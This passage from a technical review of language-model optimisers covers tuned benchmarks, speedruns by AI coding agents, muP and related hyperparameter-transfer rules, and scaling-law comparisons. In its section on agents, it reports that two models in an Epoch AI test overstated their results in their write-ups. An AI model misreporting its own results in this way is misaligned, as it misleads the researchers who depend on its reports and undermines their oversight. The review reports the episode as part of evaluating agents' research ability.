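| DiLoCo | 4 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is the fastest of the four with separate tuning for each task and falls slightly behind NAdamW with a single setting for all tasks. The comparison is slightly uneven, because 100 configurations cover a space of seven hyperparameters more thinly than a space of three. The first column of scores matters more to a group that pretrains language models, since it can tune for its own task and does not need a setting that also works on medical scans. Such a group also needs settings that keep working as the model grows, because it cannot sweep the learning rate of a very large run. AlgoPerf does not test this, because it varies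 the task and not the size of the model.

Kasimbeg and colleagues criticise the speedrun because entrants can change the optimiser and the architecture together, and because very short runs don't fully show how much an optimiser helps in longer runs. The optimiser track addresses only the first criticism.

### AI agents on small training tasks

These competitions suit AI agents because each attempt is short and gives a numerical result. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) set agents 19 tasks, each giving them the script behind one speedrun record and asking them to reproduce the next. By March 2026, four records on the official list credited an agent alongside a human. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate improvements, but similar to recent human ones. One of the agents found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people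 had missed for months.

Prime Intellect ran a much larger experiment on the optimiser track in May 2026. For two weeks it let two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, use its idle processors. They made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 processor-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

The agents' 2 per cent lead depended on human work. Their best entries combined other competitors' published methods, such as Contra-Muon, with careful sweeps of the settings. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and none improved on the baseline. The human record overtook the agents before the final round, and the agents then drew on newer entries to regain the lead. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Claude Code stopped repeatedly to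 wait for instructions, once for two and a half hours.

Some of the agents' mistakes also appear in human papers. Codex tested new optimisers without retuning the learning rate, and it sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, when loss curves are least reliable. Both agents tended to add components and seldom tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code prune its final entry and sweep some settings again, the result improved by about 20 steps.

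For the later comparison, Prime Intellect tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 processors for up to eight days. It suspected that the earlier agents had focused too much on published entries, so it restricted what the new ones could see. By then, the human record was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of running | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
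| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 was ahead after one day and also ran longest, so its final lead reflects both ability and extra time. GPT-5.5 did far worse than in May, when it could build on human entries and its own earlier work, but this time it also ran for only about a day. Prime Intellect doubts that methods from such a speedrun necessarily scale, and values the track mainly as a test of research ability. OpenAI uses the original speedrun in a similar way, with one H100 for less than a day.

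Karpathy's nanochat is a small program for training a chatbot from scratch. Its *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100s take to beat the largest GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of ability, so a lower validation loss is not enough to win. According to Blockchain News, Karpathy reported in March 2026 that the time had fallen from about three hours to two in a month, and that automated changes had also improved a 12-layer model without lengthening its training. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes a system that lowered the best loss for a small nanochat model on a fixed compute budget from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte, equivalent to a 1.3-fold speedup. Neither result shows whether the changes help a deeper model, which can respond differently to the same learning rate or starting weights.

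In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether agents could devise a new training method. It chose a recent human method that the models had not seen and measured how much of its gain they could recover with thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15 per cent. Fable 5, which came closest to the human record on the optimiser track, recovered 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which rerunning the code would have exposed in a speedrun.

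## Rules for carrying hyperparameters to larger models

Tuned comparisons and speedruns produce hyperparameters that suit one model. The same values usually give a worse loss or make training diverge on a much larger model, because the best learning rate depends on the model's width and depth, the batch size and the length of the run. Another full sweep at the larger size takes too much compute, so researchers use rules to set the values. Some rules come from a theory of how a network responds to an update, and others from curves fitted to the best values at small sizes. The rules give different values, and an optimiser scaled by a poor rule can lose its entire advantage over AdamW.

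### Why the best learning rate moves

A model's width is the length of the vectors that pass between its layers. Each output of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per input. AdamW moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and the signs of these moves follow the signs of the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. At a width of 4,096, each sum has eight times as many terms as at 512, so the same learning rate changes the output about eight times as much.

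Depth has a similar effect, because each layer adds its output to the vector passing through the network, and a deeper network makes more additions. A larger batch allows a higher learning rate, and a longer run needs a lower one. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) reports, from experiments at Apple, that at a fixed batch size the best learning rate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of training steps.

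### Deriving the rule for width

Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed the maximal update parameterisation, or muP, in 2021. It sets the starting weights and the learning rate of each layer so that the best base learning rate stays the same as width grows. The original theory concerns networks of infinite width and is hard to follow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues reduce it to a few lines of algebra by considering a single update on a single training example.

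Take a layer that computes h = Wx, with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. The entries of x are about 1 in size at any width. Backpropagation gives a vector δ with one number per output, and the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

G = δxᵀ

The optimiser turns G into an update Q(G) and scales it by η. For a different input x′, the layer's output therefore changes by ηQ(G)x′, apart from the sign. The muP condition is that each entry of this change keeps the same size as the width grows:

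ηQ(G)x′ ∝ 1

If the change grew with width, wide models would diverge. If it shrank, their layers would barely learn.

The derivation relies on one fact about xᵀx′, the sum of d_in products of matching entries. Both vectors come from the same weights, so their entries are correlated, and the sum grows in proportion to d_in. (With unrelated entries it would grow only as √d_in.)

AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by its own magnitude, which leaves only the sign of δᵢxⱼ. Each output then changes by η times a sum of d_in terms, sign(xⱼ)x′ⱼ, which again grows in proportion to d_in. Keeping the change constant requires

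η ∝ 1/d_in

Muon orthogonalises the gradient. The matrix δxᵀ has one non-zero singular value, ‖δ‖‖x‖, and orthogonalisation sets it to 1:

Q(G) = δxᵀ / (‖δ‖‖x‖)

Q(G)x′ = (δ/‖δ‖) × (xᵀx′/‖x‖)

The vector δ/‖δ‖ has length 1 spread over d_out entries, so each entry is about 1/√d_out. In the other factor, xᵀx′ grows as d_in and ‖x‖ as √d_in, which leaves √d_in. The product grows as √(d_in/d_out), and the condition gives

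η ∝ √(d_out/d_in)

Suppose all entries of x and x′ are 1 or −1 and the two vectors agree in three quarters of positions, so that xᵀx′ = d/2. With a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW changes each output by 0.256 at width 512 and by 2.048 at width 4,096. Bringing the change at width 4,096 back to 0.256 requires a learning rate of 0.000125. For a square matrix, one factor of Muon's update has entries of size 1/√d, and the other gives √d/2 when multiplied by x′. The entries of Q(G)x′ therefore have size one half at both widths, and Muon's learning rate can stay the same.

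The embedding and output matrices each have one side set by the vocabulary size, which does not grow with the model. The rules therefore adjust hyperparameters differently for different matrices when the width increases from 512 to 4,096.

| Matrix | Side that grows | AdamW's learning rate | Muon's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Output | Unchanged | 2.8 times higher |
| Hidden matrices | Both | 8 times lower | Unchanged |
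| Output layer | Input | 8 times lower | 2.8 times lower |

One sentence in the paper reverses the signs of Muon's exponents for the embedding and output layers, so the values here follow the formula and its derivation. Most Muon users train these two layers with Adam, so only the middle row of the last column usually matters.

Qiu and colleagues tested the rules on three-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 4,096, trained on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText. They tuned the learning rate at width 128 and carried it over to the wider models. For every optimiser, muP gave a lower loss in those models than leaving the learning rate unchanged. It worked almost perfectly for Muon, but the best learning rate drifted upwards with width for AdaMuon, which applies Adam to Muon's orthogonalised update, and for Shampoo with Adam grafting. Grafting takes the direction of the update from Shampoo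 and its overall size from Adam.

The drift arises because the theory is simplified to one example. It therefore assumes that the update consists of a few strong directions, but matrix preconditioning spreads the update over many. If the optimiser also fixes the update's overall size, each direction is weaker than the theory expects, and more so in wide models. Qiu and colleagues found two remedies. Preconditioning in blocks of fixed size, such as 128 by 128, limits the spread. Spectral normalisation rescales the update so that its largest singular value has the size muP requires, which takes two matrix-vector products per layer at each step. Muon's orthogonalisation already controls that singular value, which explains why its hyperparameters transfer well.

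Transfer is less exact in longer runs. With 20 training tokens per parameter, muP's learning rates were close to optimal at widths from 256 to 2,048. But in larger sweeps with Adam in 2024, Everett and co-workers found that muP could leave the learning rate considerably too high. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a further correction when the width varies more than tenfold.

### Matching the size of AdamW's updates

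Moonshot and NVIDIA set Muon's learning rate differently. They rescale Muon's updates until their entries are about as large as AdamW's, and then use AdamW's learning rate. The measure of size is the root mean square (RMS) of the entries. An orthogonal matrix of width n has n² entries whose squares sum to n, so its RMS is 1/√n. For AdamW, if the gradient is mostly noise and the momentum constant is 0.9, the RMS of the update before the learning rate is √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.2. Moonshot's rule therefore multiplies Muon's update by

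0.2 × √max(d_in, d_out)

SOAP does not need such a factor. Khona and colleagues point out that its updates have the same RMS as AdamW's, because rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries.

This rule differs from muP in its factor of √n. It sets Muon's step on a hidden matrix to AdamW's learning rate times 0.2√n, while muP keeps that step constant as width grows. The table shows a hidden matrix scaled from width 512, with an AdamW learning rate of 0.004, to width 4,096.

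| How AdamW's learning rate changes | Learning rate at 4,096 | Muon's step at 512 | Muon's step at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| Falls as 1/width, as muP prescribes for AdamW | 0.0005 | 0.018 | 0.0064 |
| Falls as 1/√width | 0.0014 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Muon's step grows by √8, about 2.8, in the first row and shrinks by the same factor in the second. Qiu and colleagues tested both versions on their three-layer models, and neither carried the best learning rate to wider models. They call the rule incorrect, and they say the same of applying AdamW's 1/width rule directly to Muon, as Shah and co-workers did, which makes the steps too small in every layer.

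The last row shows what a researcher can repair by hand. If trying a few global learning rates at the larger size shows that one about 2.8 times lower works best, using it restores muP's step for the hidden matrices. This does not fix the layers that Adam trains. Under muP, the embedding's learning rate should stay the same and the output layer's should fall eightfold, so a global cut of 2.8 leaves the embedding's rate 2.8 times too low and the output layer's 2.8 times too high. A separate learning rate for these layers, which Wen and colleagues tuned for Muon, avoids the problem.

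NVIDIA's learning rates are a partial repair of this kind. Khona and colleagues used 0.0010 for a model of width 2,688 and 0.0008 for two models of width 4,096. Both rates come to about 0.05 when multiplied by √width, so Muon's step on a square matrix was nearly the same size in all three models. A fourth model, of width 2,048, had a learning rate of 0.0016, which made its step about 40 per cent larger. The models differ in architecture, so the agreement among the first three may be partly coincidence.

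The two rules rest on opposite assumptions about AdamW's updates. For a given RMS, an n × n update concentrated in one direction has a largest singular value √n times that of an update spread evenly over all directions. Derivations of muP assume that AdamW's updates are concentrated, while RMS matching assumes that Muon's evenly spread updates have the same effect as AdamW's. Moonshot still reported good transfer. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because Moonshot increased batch size, run length and depth together with width, which takes the experiment outside muP's assumptions, and because it took AdamW's learning rates from fitted curves that need not fall as 1/width.

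### Depth

Depth rules multiply the output that each block adds to the running vector h by a factor that shrinks with the number of layers L:

h ← h + L^(−a) × F(h)

At the start of training, the blocks' outputs are random and unrelated, so L of them add up to about √L times one output. Depth-muP, which Yang and co-workers derived, uses a multiplier of 1/√L (a = ½) to keep the total steady. During training, however, the changes in different blocks tend to point the same way and add up in proportion to L. CompleteP, which Dey and co-workers at Cerebras published in 2025, therefore uses 1/L (a = 1).

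Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, trace the difference to the number of matrices in a block. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. Write W₁ and W₂ for the sizes of the matrices, U₁ and U₂ for the sizes of their updates, and m for the multiplier. After an update the product contains three new terms, one with only the second matrix changed, one with only the first changed, and one with both changed. For each term to matter without the total exploding, each must contribute about 1/L:

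m U₂ W₁ ∝ 1/L

m W₂ U₁ ∝ 1/L

m U₂ U₁ ∝ 1/L

Multiplying the first two conditions and dividing by the third gives m W₂ W₁ ∝ 1/L. If the weights keep their ordinary size, the multiplier must be 1/L, as in CompleteP. A block with a single matrix only has to satisfy m U ∝ 1/L, so a multiplier of 1/√L also works if the updates are smaller. In a two-matrix block with that multiplier, the term in which both matrices change, summed over the whole network, shrinks as 1/√L with depth. Transformer blocks apply several matrices in sequence, so Zheng and colleagues recommend CompleteP for them.

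When a model trained with AdamW grows from 32 to 128 layers, Depth-muP halves the residual multiplier and the learning rate of the hidden matrices. CompleteP cuts the multiplier to a quarter and keeps the learning rate the same. Muon's learning rate also stays the same with a 1/L multiplier, because orthogonalisation removes the effect of depth on the size of the gradient.

Experiments conflict on which rule is better. In GPT-2-style models, Zheng and colleagues found stable training and good transfer with 1/L, while 1/√L often failed. Qiu and colleagues compared 1/L only against using no multiplier, in models of 3 to 192 layers, and found it better for every optimiser. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate carried over under both rules, and that 1/√L gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. They point out that the public code for CompleteP uses one value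 of AdamW's constant ε for all weights, contrary to the advice in the CompleteP paper, which may have affected the earlier comparison. Their models also normalise the vectors inside attention, which makes training more stable, although transfer still worked without it. The fading term shrinks only as 1/√L, which is about 0.18 at 32 layers, so the theoretical objection to Depth-muP may matter little in practice at ordinary depths.

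### Batch size and run length

Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend the rules to batch size and duration by treating training as a noisy path through the space of weights. Two runs should follow similar paths if they make the same progress and collect the same noise for each token they process. When the batch grows by a factor κ and the number of tokens stays the same, this requires

η → √κ × η, λ → √κ × λ, 1 − β → κ(1 − β)

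with κ times fewer steps. Weight decay removes a share ηλ of the weights per step, so each step now removes κ times as much and the total over the run is unchanged. The change to β₁ and β₂ keeps AdamW's averages over the same number of tokens, which is also how Marek and colleagues made Adam work with tiny batches.

For a run with κ times as many tokens, the simplest version of the rule is to make the batch κ times larger and keep the number of steps and every other hyperparameter the same. The longer run then follows the same path with less noise. If the batch size has to stay fixed, applying the batch rule divides the learning rate and weight decay by √κ and multiplies the number of steps by κ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this matched the best learning rates almost exactly. Bjorck and co-workers fitted the trend instead of deriving it and got exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 depending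 on model size, a range centred on the predicted ½.

As an example of the combined rule for AdamW, suppose the width grows from 512 to 4,096, the depth doubles, the number of tokens grows 128-fold to keep the ratio of tokens to parameters, and the batch grows eightfold. The width rule divides the learning rate by 8, and the rule for batch and duration divides it by a further √(128/8) = 4, so it falls from 0.004 to 0.000125. The width rule multiplies the weight decay coefficient λ by 8 and the rule for batch and duration divides it by 4, so λ doubles. Each step then applies a sixteenth of the decay, but the run has 16 times as many steps, so the total decay is unchanged.

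Mlodozeniec and colleagues used one dataset and one shape of learning rate schedule, a cosine curve. The best shape probably changes with run length too. They tried, at five run lengths, 4,842 schedules in which the learning rate fell in steps, and the best schedule for a short run was never the start of the best one for a longer run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the rules to test whether tuning each type of module separately on a small model still helps at scale. They tuned separate settings for 13 types of module on a model with 50 million parameters, trained on 1.6 billion tokens. A model with one shared set of tuned values needed 2.3 times as long to reach the same loss. They then transferred both sets, without further tuning, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times the compute. The separate settings still trained faster, but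 the speed-up had shrunk to about 1.3-fold. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not know whether the transfer was imperfect or the gain itself fades in larger models. The same uncertainty applies to comparisons of optimisers.

### Fitting the best values directly

A fitted law needs no theory of updates. The formula with which Wen and colleagues chose settings for their largest model gives the best value h of each scale-sensitive hyperparameter from the model size N and token budget D:

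h(N, D) = cN^(−A)D^(−B) + k

The rule has four constants for each hyperparameter and optimiser, fitted to the best values at 12 combinations of N and D. In the full sweep run to check the rule at 1.2 billion parameters, the settings it predicted for AdamW gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, a difference equivalent to about 2.5 per cent of the training tokens.

This is a good result, but it extrapolates only a short way. The test model was 2.3 times the size of the largest fitted model and only 1.5 times as wide. The check covered one of four token budgets, and Wen and colleagues did not run it for Muon. When Xin fitted only two tiny models, the predicted settings worsened the loss of a third.

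DeepSeek fitted its laws to total compute C instead. Its first language-model report, from 2024, gives an AdamW learning rate that falls as C^(−0.125) and a batch size that grows as C^0.327. Going from width 512 to 4,096 at fixed depth and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters takes 4,096 times the compute, so the learning rate falls 2.8-fold and the batch grows 15-fold. By the square-root rule, this is equivalent to cutting the learning rate 11-fold at a fixed batch size, which is not far from muP's eightfold cut for the hidden matrices.

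The 2.8-fold cut also bears on the dispute about Muon. Under these conditions compute grows as the fourth power of width, so C^(−0.125) scales as 1/√width. A developer who took AdamW's learning rate from such a law and then matched Muon's update sizes to AdamW's would keep Muon's step on the hidden matrices constant, as muP prescribes. Moonshot relied on fitted learning rates, which could therefore have cancelled the error in its scaling factor.

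*Power Lines* (Bergsma et al., Cerebras, 2025) fits scaling laws for weight decay and batch size. It describes weight decay by the timescale 1/(ηλ), the number of steps over which decay shrinks the effect of an old update. The paper found that the best timescale, as a fraction of the run, follows a power law in the number of tokens per parameter. Models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter should therefore use the same fraction, so the weight decay per step, ηλ, has to fall as runs get longer.

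### Weight decay and the case against muP

Several groups have found that muP transfers AdamW's learning rate well only with "independent" weight decay, which keeps the decay per step, ηλ, fixed when muP lowers η. If muP divides η by 8, λ has to be 8 times larger. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that this correction is the main reason the learning rate transfers.

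Kosson and colleagues measure the size of each update relative to the weights it changes. At the start of training, the weights are random and poorly aligned with the inputs, while the updates are well aligned, so in a wide network a small relative change in the weights causes a large relative change in the output. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment grows as √width, and muP shrinks the updates to compensate. But in the Llama-style models they tracked, this ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow models need relative updates of the same size.

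Under AdamW, the weights grow until the shrinkage from weight decay balances the growth from updates. At that balance, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Ordinary muP lowers η for wider models and leaves λ alone, so the wide model's updates stay too small for the rest of the run. Independent weight decay keeps ηλ fixed when η changes, so the updates recover to the same relative size as in the narrow model.

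The theory fails because real batches are large. The update from one example strongly changes the output for that example. Updates from the other examples in the batch interfere, each with a relative strength of about 1/√width, and the interference from B examples adds up to about √(B/width). Kosson and colleagues used 1,048,576 tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, which gives about 23. The interference is then much larger than the effect muP was built to control, except early in training, when the gradients of different examples still point in similar directions.

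On this account, muP mainly acts as a warmup. In a model 16 times wider than the base, early updates are 16 times smaller than they would be without muP, and the difference then fades. To test this, Kosson and colleagues replaced muP with a warmup in which the learning rate rose exponentially. The best learning rate transferred about as well as with muP, although muP was slightly more stable at high learning rates. A linear warmup worked less well, even when it lasted half the run. The experiments used AdamW and models of up to a billion parameters.

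Developers can still use muP with independent weight decay, since the method works even if the original explanation for it is wrong. But the findings weaken the case for trusting muP's exponents far beyond the tested widths. Lourie and colleagues' evidence that larger models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters weakens it further, because a rule can look right just by giving a value within a wide range of good ones. Kosson and colleagues expect Muon to avoid much of the problem, as its updates can keep a low and steady alignment throughout training. This may also explain why Muon needs less warmup than AdamW.

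Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay needs its own rule when larger models are also trained for longer. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best decay per step (ηλ) fell as 1/width for AdamW, Muon and Shampoo. When they held total compute fixed and varied only model size, a constant decay per step worked best, in line with Bergsma and co-workers. At 20 tokens per parameter, a constant λ works for AdamW because muP already lowers η as 1/width. Muon's learning rate stays the same, so λ itself must fall. Keeping Muon's λ fixed, as is customary with AdamW, therefore applies too much decay to larger models.

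### Steady gains of 1.4, or a fall to 1.1

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the newer optimisers' performance in larger models depends on these rules. They trained Llama-style models with 190 million, 380 million, 640 million and 1.4 billion parameters on FineWeb, at 20 tokens per parameter. All four have 32 layers, with widths of 512, 768, 1,024 and 1,536. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model only.

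| Optimiser | Best learning rate | Best weight decay per step | Loss at 190 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 3.236 |
| Muon | 0.008 | 0.00032 | 3.178 |
| Shampoo | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 3.178 |
| SOAP | 0.032 | 0.0002 | 3.175 |

When hyperparameters were carried to larger models using muP, with weight decay per step scaled as 1/width, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo to reach the same loss at every model size. When the learning rate and weight decay were left at their small-model values, the gains over AdamW shrank quickly as the models grew.

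For Muon, the researchers also removed one rule at a time, and removing either one eliminated a large part of the gain at scale. The result for muP is surprising, because muP leaves Muon's learning rate for the hidden matrices unchanged. By the formulas above, it affects only the output layer, which Adam trains in these runs. In a further test, they scaled both Muon's learning rate and its decay as 1/width, which works for AdamW, and Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

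Muon's speedup fell to that level in Wen and colleagues' benchmark. Qiu and colleagues copied the benchmark's widths and depth, so model shape cannot explain the disagreement, but other parts of the design differ.

The 1.1 speedup comes from runs at eight times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, which Qiu and colleagues did not try. At the Chinchilla ratio, the speedup was only about 1.2, so the token budget explains only a small part of the gap.

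Batch size makes the disagreement harder to explain. Qiu and colleagues used about 130,000 tokens per step, less than a third of Wen and colleagues' smallest batch. Since larger batches tend to favour Muon, its lead should have been larger in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, where it shrank.

The two groups also measure speedup differently. Wen and colleagues ask how many more tokens AdamW would need at the same model size, while Qiu and colleagues ask how much more compute it would need if model size could also grow. Applied to Wen and colleagues' losses at the Chinchilla ratio, the compute measure still gives Muon a speedup that declines with model size, from about 1.5 at 130 million parameters to 1.3 at 520 million and 1.2 at 1.2 billion.

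The hyperparameter settings at the largest size are the most likely cause. Wen and colleagues tuned Muon far less than AdamW at that size, and they assumed its weight decay need not change with scale. Qiu and colleagues showed that scaling errors of this kind can reduce a gain of 1.4 to less than 1.1.

The opposite error is also possible, because Qiu and colleagues never swept AdamW fully on their larger models. If AdamW was tuned less well as models grew, the newer optimisers' speedups would look steadier than they are. A loss 0.5 per cent above AdamW's best would inflate a speedup by about 10 per cent. Qiu and colleagues did try halving and doubling the learning rate and the weight decay on the larger models, and no change improved the loss by more than the noise, about 0.1 per cent. This check is reassuring but coarse, and it left the batch size fixed, although Wen and colleagues found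 that AdamW's best batch size changes with scale. The runs also became 7.4 times longer at a constant batch size, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rule would cut the learning rate by a further factor of 2.7 to account for this. Qiu and colleagues saw the best learning rate fall only slowly, but they warn that this drift may make their rule fail at larger sizes.

Yu and colleagues retuned every optimiser at each size and got results in between, with a modest decline for both Muon and SOAP. Part of the decline in Wen and colleagues' benchmark therefore probably comes from Muon's settings, and part may be real. Rerunning the benchmark's largest models with Qiu and colleagues' rules would help separate the two. A wider range of sizes would help more, because the widths in both studies span only a factor of three, and over that range muP and RMS matching give Muon learning rates that differ by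 a factor of 1.7.

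## Whether an optimiser changes the slope of the scaling law

The disagreement over speedups of 1.4 and 1.1 concerns models of about a billion parameters. A developer planning a model a hundred times larger needs to know how the speedup changes with size. An optimiser that improves the constant in a scaling law saves the same share of compute at every size, while one that improves the exponent saves a larger share as models grow.

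Suppose AdamW's reducible loss shrinks as C^(−0.18), where C is the training compute, and a rival needs 1.4 times less compute at 130 million parameters. If the rival's exponent is p′ instead of p = 0.18, its speedup in a run with C times the compute of that first one is

1.4 × C^(p′/p − 1)

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, each row of the table uses 100 times as much compute as the one above.

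| Parameters | Same exponent (0.18) | Exponent 5% larger (0.189) | Exponent 5% smaller (0.171) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 13 billion | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 130 billion | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Qiu and colleagues found a steady speedup of 1.4 under muP, which fits the first column of speedups, and Wen and colleagues found a decline, which fits the last. The exponents in the last two columns differ from AdamW's by only 0.009, less than the 0.024 between the original and corrected fits to the Chinchilla runs. The table also assumes that both optimisers have the same irreducible loss. If they don't, the difference in irreducible loss eventually outweighs any difference in slope.

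### The forecast for 7 billion parameters

Wen and colleagues fitted one law to AdamW and another to Muon, using 16 runs for five constants per law:

AdamW: L = 21.4289/N^0.1555 + 276.4235/D^0.2804 + 1.7324

Muon: L = 32.7458/N^0.1864 + 59.0221/D^0.2074 + 1.8063

At 1.2 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio, the laws predict losses of 2.902 for AdamW and 2.886 for Muon, within 0.003 of the measured values. Wen and colleagues then extended the laws to 7 billion parameters at the same ratio, or 140 billion tokens, and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

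| Part of the loss at 7 billion parameters | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.631 | 0.479 | −0.152 |
| Token term | 0.207 | 0.288 | +0.081 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.732 | 1.806 | +0.074 |
| Total | 2.571 | 2.573 | +0.002 |

The predicted gap of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). It is also the sum of three much larger differences that nearly cancel. The two curves cross at about 5 billion parameters, but moving Muon's curve up or down by 0.005 shifts the crossing to about 3 billion or 10 billion.

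The forecast gives little evidence about the slope. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the exponent of the reducible loss in compute is 0.100 for AdamW and 0.098 for Muon. Muon does worse in the long run in the forecast because its fitted irreducible loss is higher, although both optimisers trained on the same text. The extrapolation also depends heavily on the losses at 1.2 billion parameters, the size at which Muon was tuned least.

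### Separate laws whose constants trade off

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such separate laws can be trusted. They trained more than 250 models with AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP and Scion, a close relative of Muon. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and came from two families, one modelled on OLMo 2 and the other on Llama, each with its own web dataset. They trained each size on 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 to 10 times the Chinchilla ratio. They tuned all the hyperparameters at 50 million parameters and retuned only the learning rate at larger sizes.

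They refitted each optimiser's law repeatedly, leaving out one run each time. The predictions barely changed, but the constants varied widely. AdamW's A was 4,966 ± 4,612, and Shampoo's B was 96 ± 973. The constants moved in pairs, because a larger A can make up for a larger α. For example, raising AdamW's α from 0.49 to 0.52 and multiplying A by 1.8 leaves the size term unchanged at 300 million parameters and changes it by only about 5 per cent at 50 million and 1.5 billion. Small shifts in the other constants can offset most of that change.

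The separate fits also contradict those of Wen and colleagues. In the fits of Volkova and colleagues, Muon has a lower irreducible loss E than AdamW (1.90 against 2.11) and a smaller α (0.40 against 0.49), while in those of Wen and colleagues it has a higher E and a larger α. The two teams used different text, so their values need not match, but if Muon really changes E or α, the direction of the change should be the same in both. Across the five optimisers, the estimates of E range from 1.80 to 2.11, which is hard to explain if E is the entropy of the text.

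The published error ranges understate the uncertainty because they give the plain spread of the refits, each of which leaves out one of about 25 runs and so changes the fit only slightly. The standard jackknife formula estimates the standard error by multiplying this spread by the square root of one less than the number of runs, here about five. With that correction, the gap of 0.21 between the two irreducible losses is no longer clearly different from zero.

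### One law with two factors per optimiser

Volkova and colleagues' remedy is to give all the optimisers the same law and let each one rescale its inputs:

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E

They fit A, B, α, β and E to the AdamW runs, then hold those values fixed and fit only ρ_N and ρ_D for each of the other optimisers. A ρ_N of 1.1 would mean that the model behaves as if it had 10 per cent more parameters, and a ρ_D of 2 would mean that each token counts as two. Both are 1 for AdamW.

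| Optimiser | ρ_N, OLMo family | ρ_D, OLMo family | ρ_N, Llama family | ρ_D, Llama family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.02 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 0.95 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 0.99 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

The size factors are all close to 1, so the optimisers differ mainly in how much they gain from each token. Muon's token factor of 1.41 in the Llama family is close to the speedups in the tuned comparisons, but its 2.08 in the OLMo family is much higher. The gain may depend on the architecture and the text. Keeping the smallest model's warmup and weight decay may also have hurt AdamW more, since Wen and colleagues found that AdamW needs new values for both as scale changes.

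The shared law predicts better than the separate laws beyond the fitted sizes. Volkova and colleagues fitted both kinds of law to models below one billion parameters, then predicted the losses at 1.5 billion, about twice the size of the largest fitted model. For every optimiser, the shared law's mean squared error was less than half that of the separate laws, so its typical error was smaller by about 30 per cent or more.

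The improvement comes from assuming that ρ_N and ρ_D are constant. If ρ_N is 1, AdamW needs exactly ρ_D times as many tokens to match the other optimiser at every model size and run length. The law therefore cannot represent a speedup that shrinks with model size, as in Wen and colleagues' measurements, or one that grows. The data do not fully agree with this restriction, even within the fitted range. Muon's fit error is 0.00031 in the OLMo family and 0.00007 in the Llama family, compared with about 0.00001 when Muon is fitted with its own law. Some of the excess arises because the law has two free constants instead of five, but some may reflect real differences in slope. Volkova and colleagues limit the factors to the sizes and token budgets they fitted.

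The split into two factors is also less stable than it appears in the table. When the researchers replaced tokens with running time on eight H100 processors, Muon's size factor became 1.22 and its compute factor 1.01, so nearly all of its advantage moved from the compute factor to the size factor. Running time depends on model size as well as tokens, which mixes the two factors. SOAP still had the highest compute factor, 1.44, despite its slow steps. These running-time figures depend heavily on how efficient the code is.

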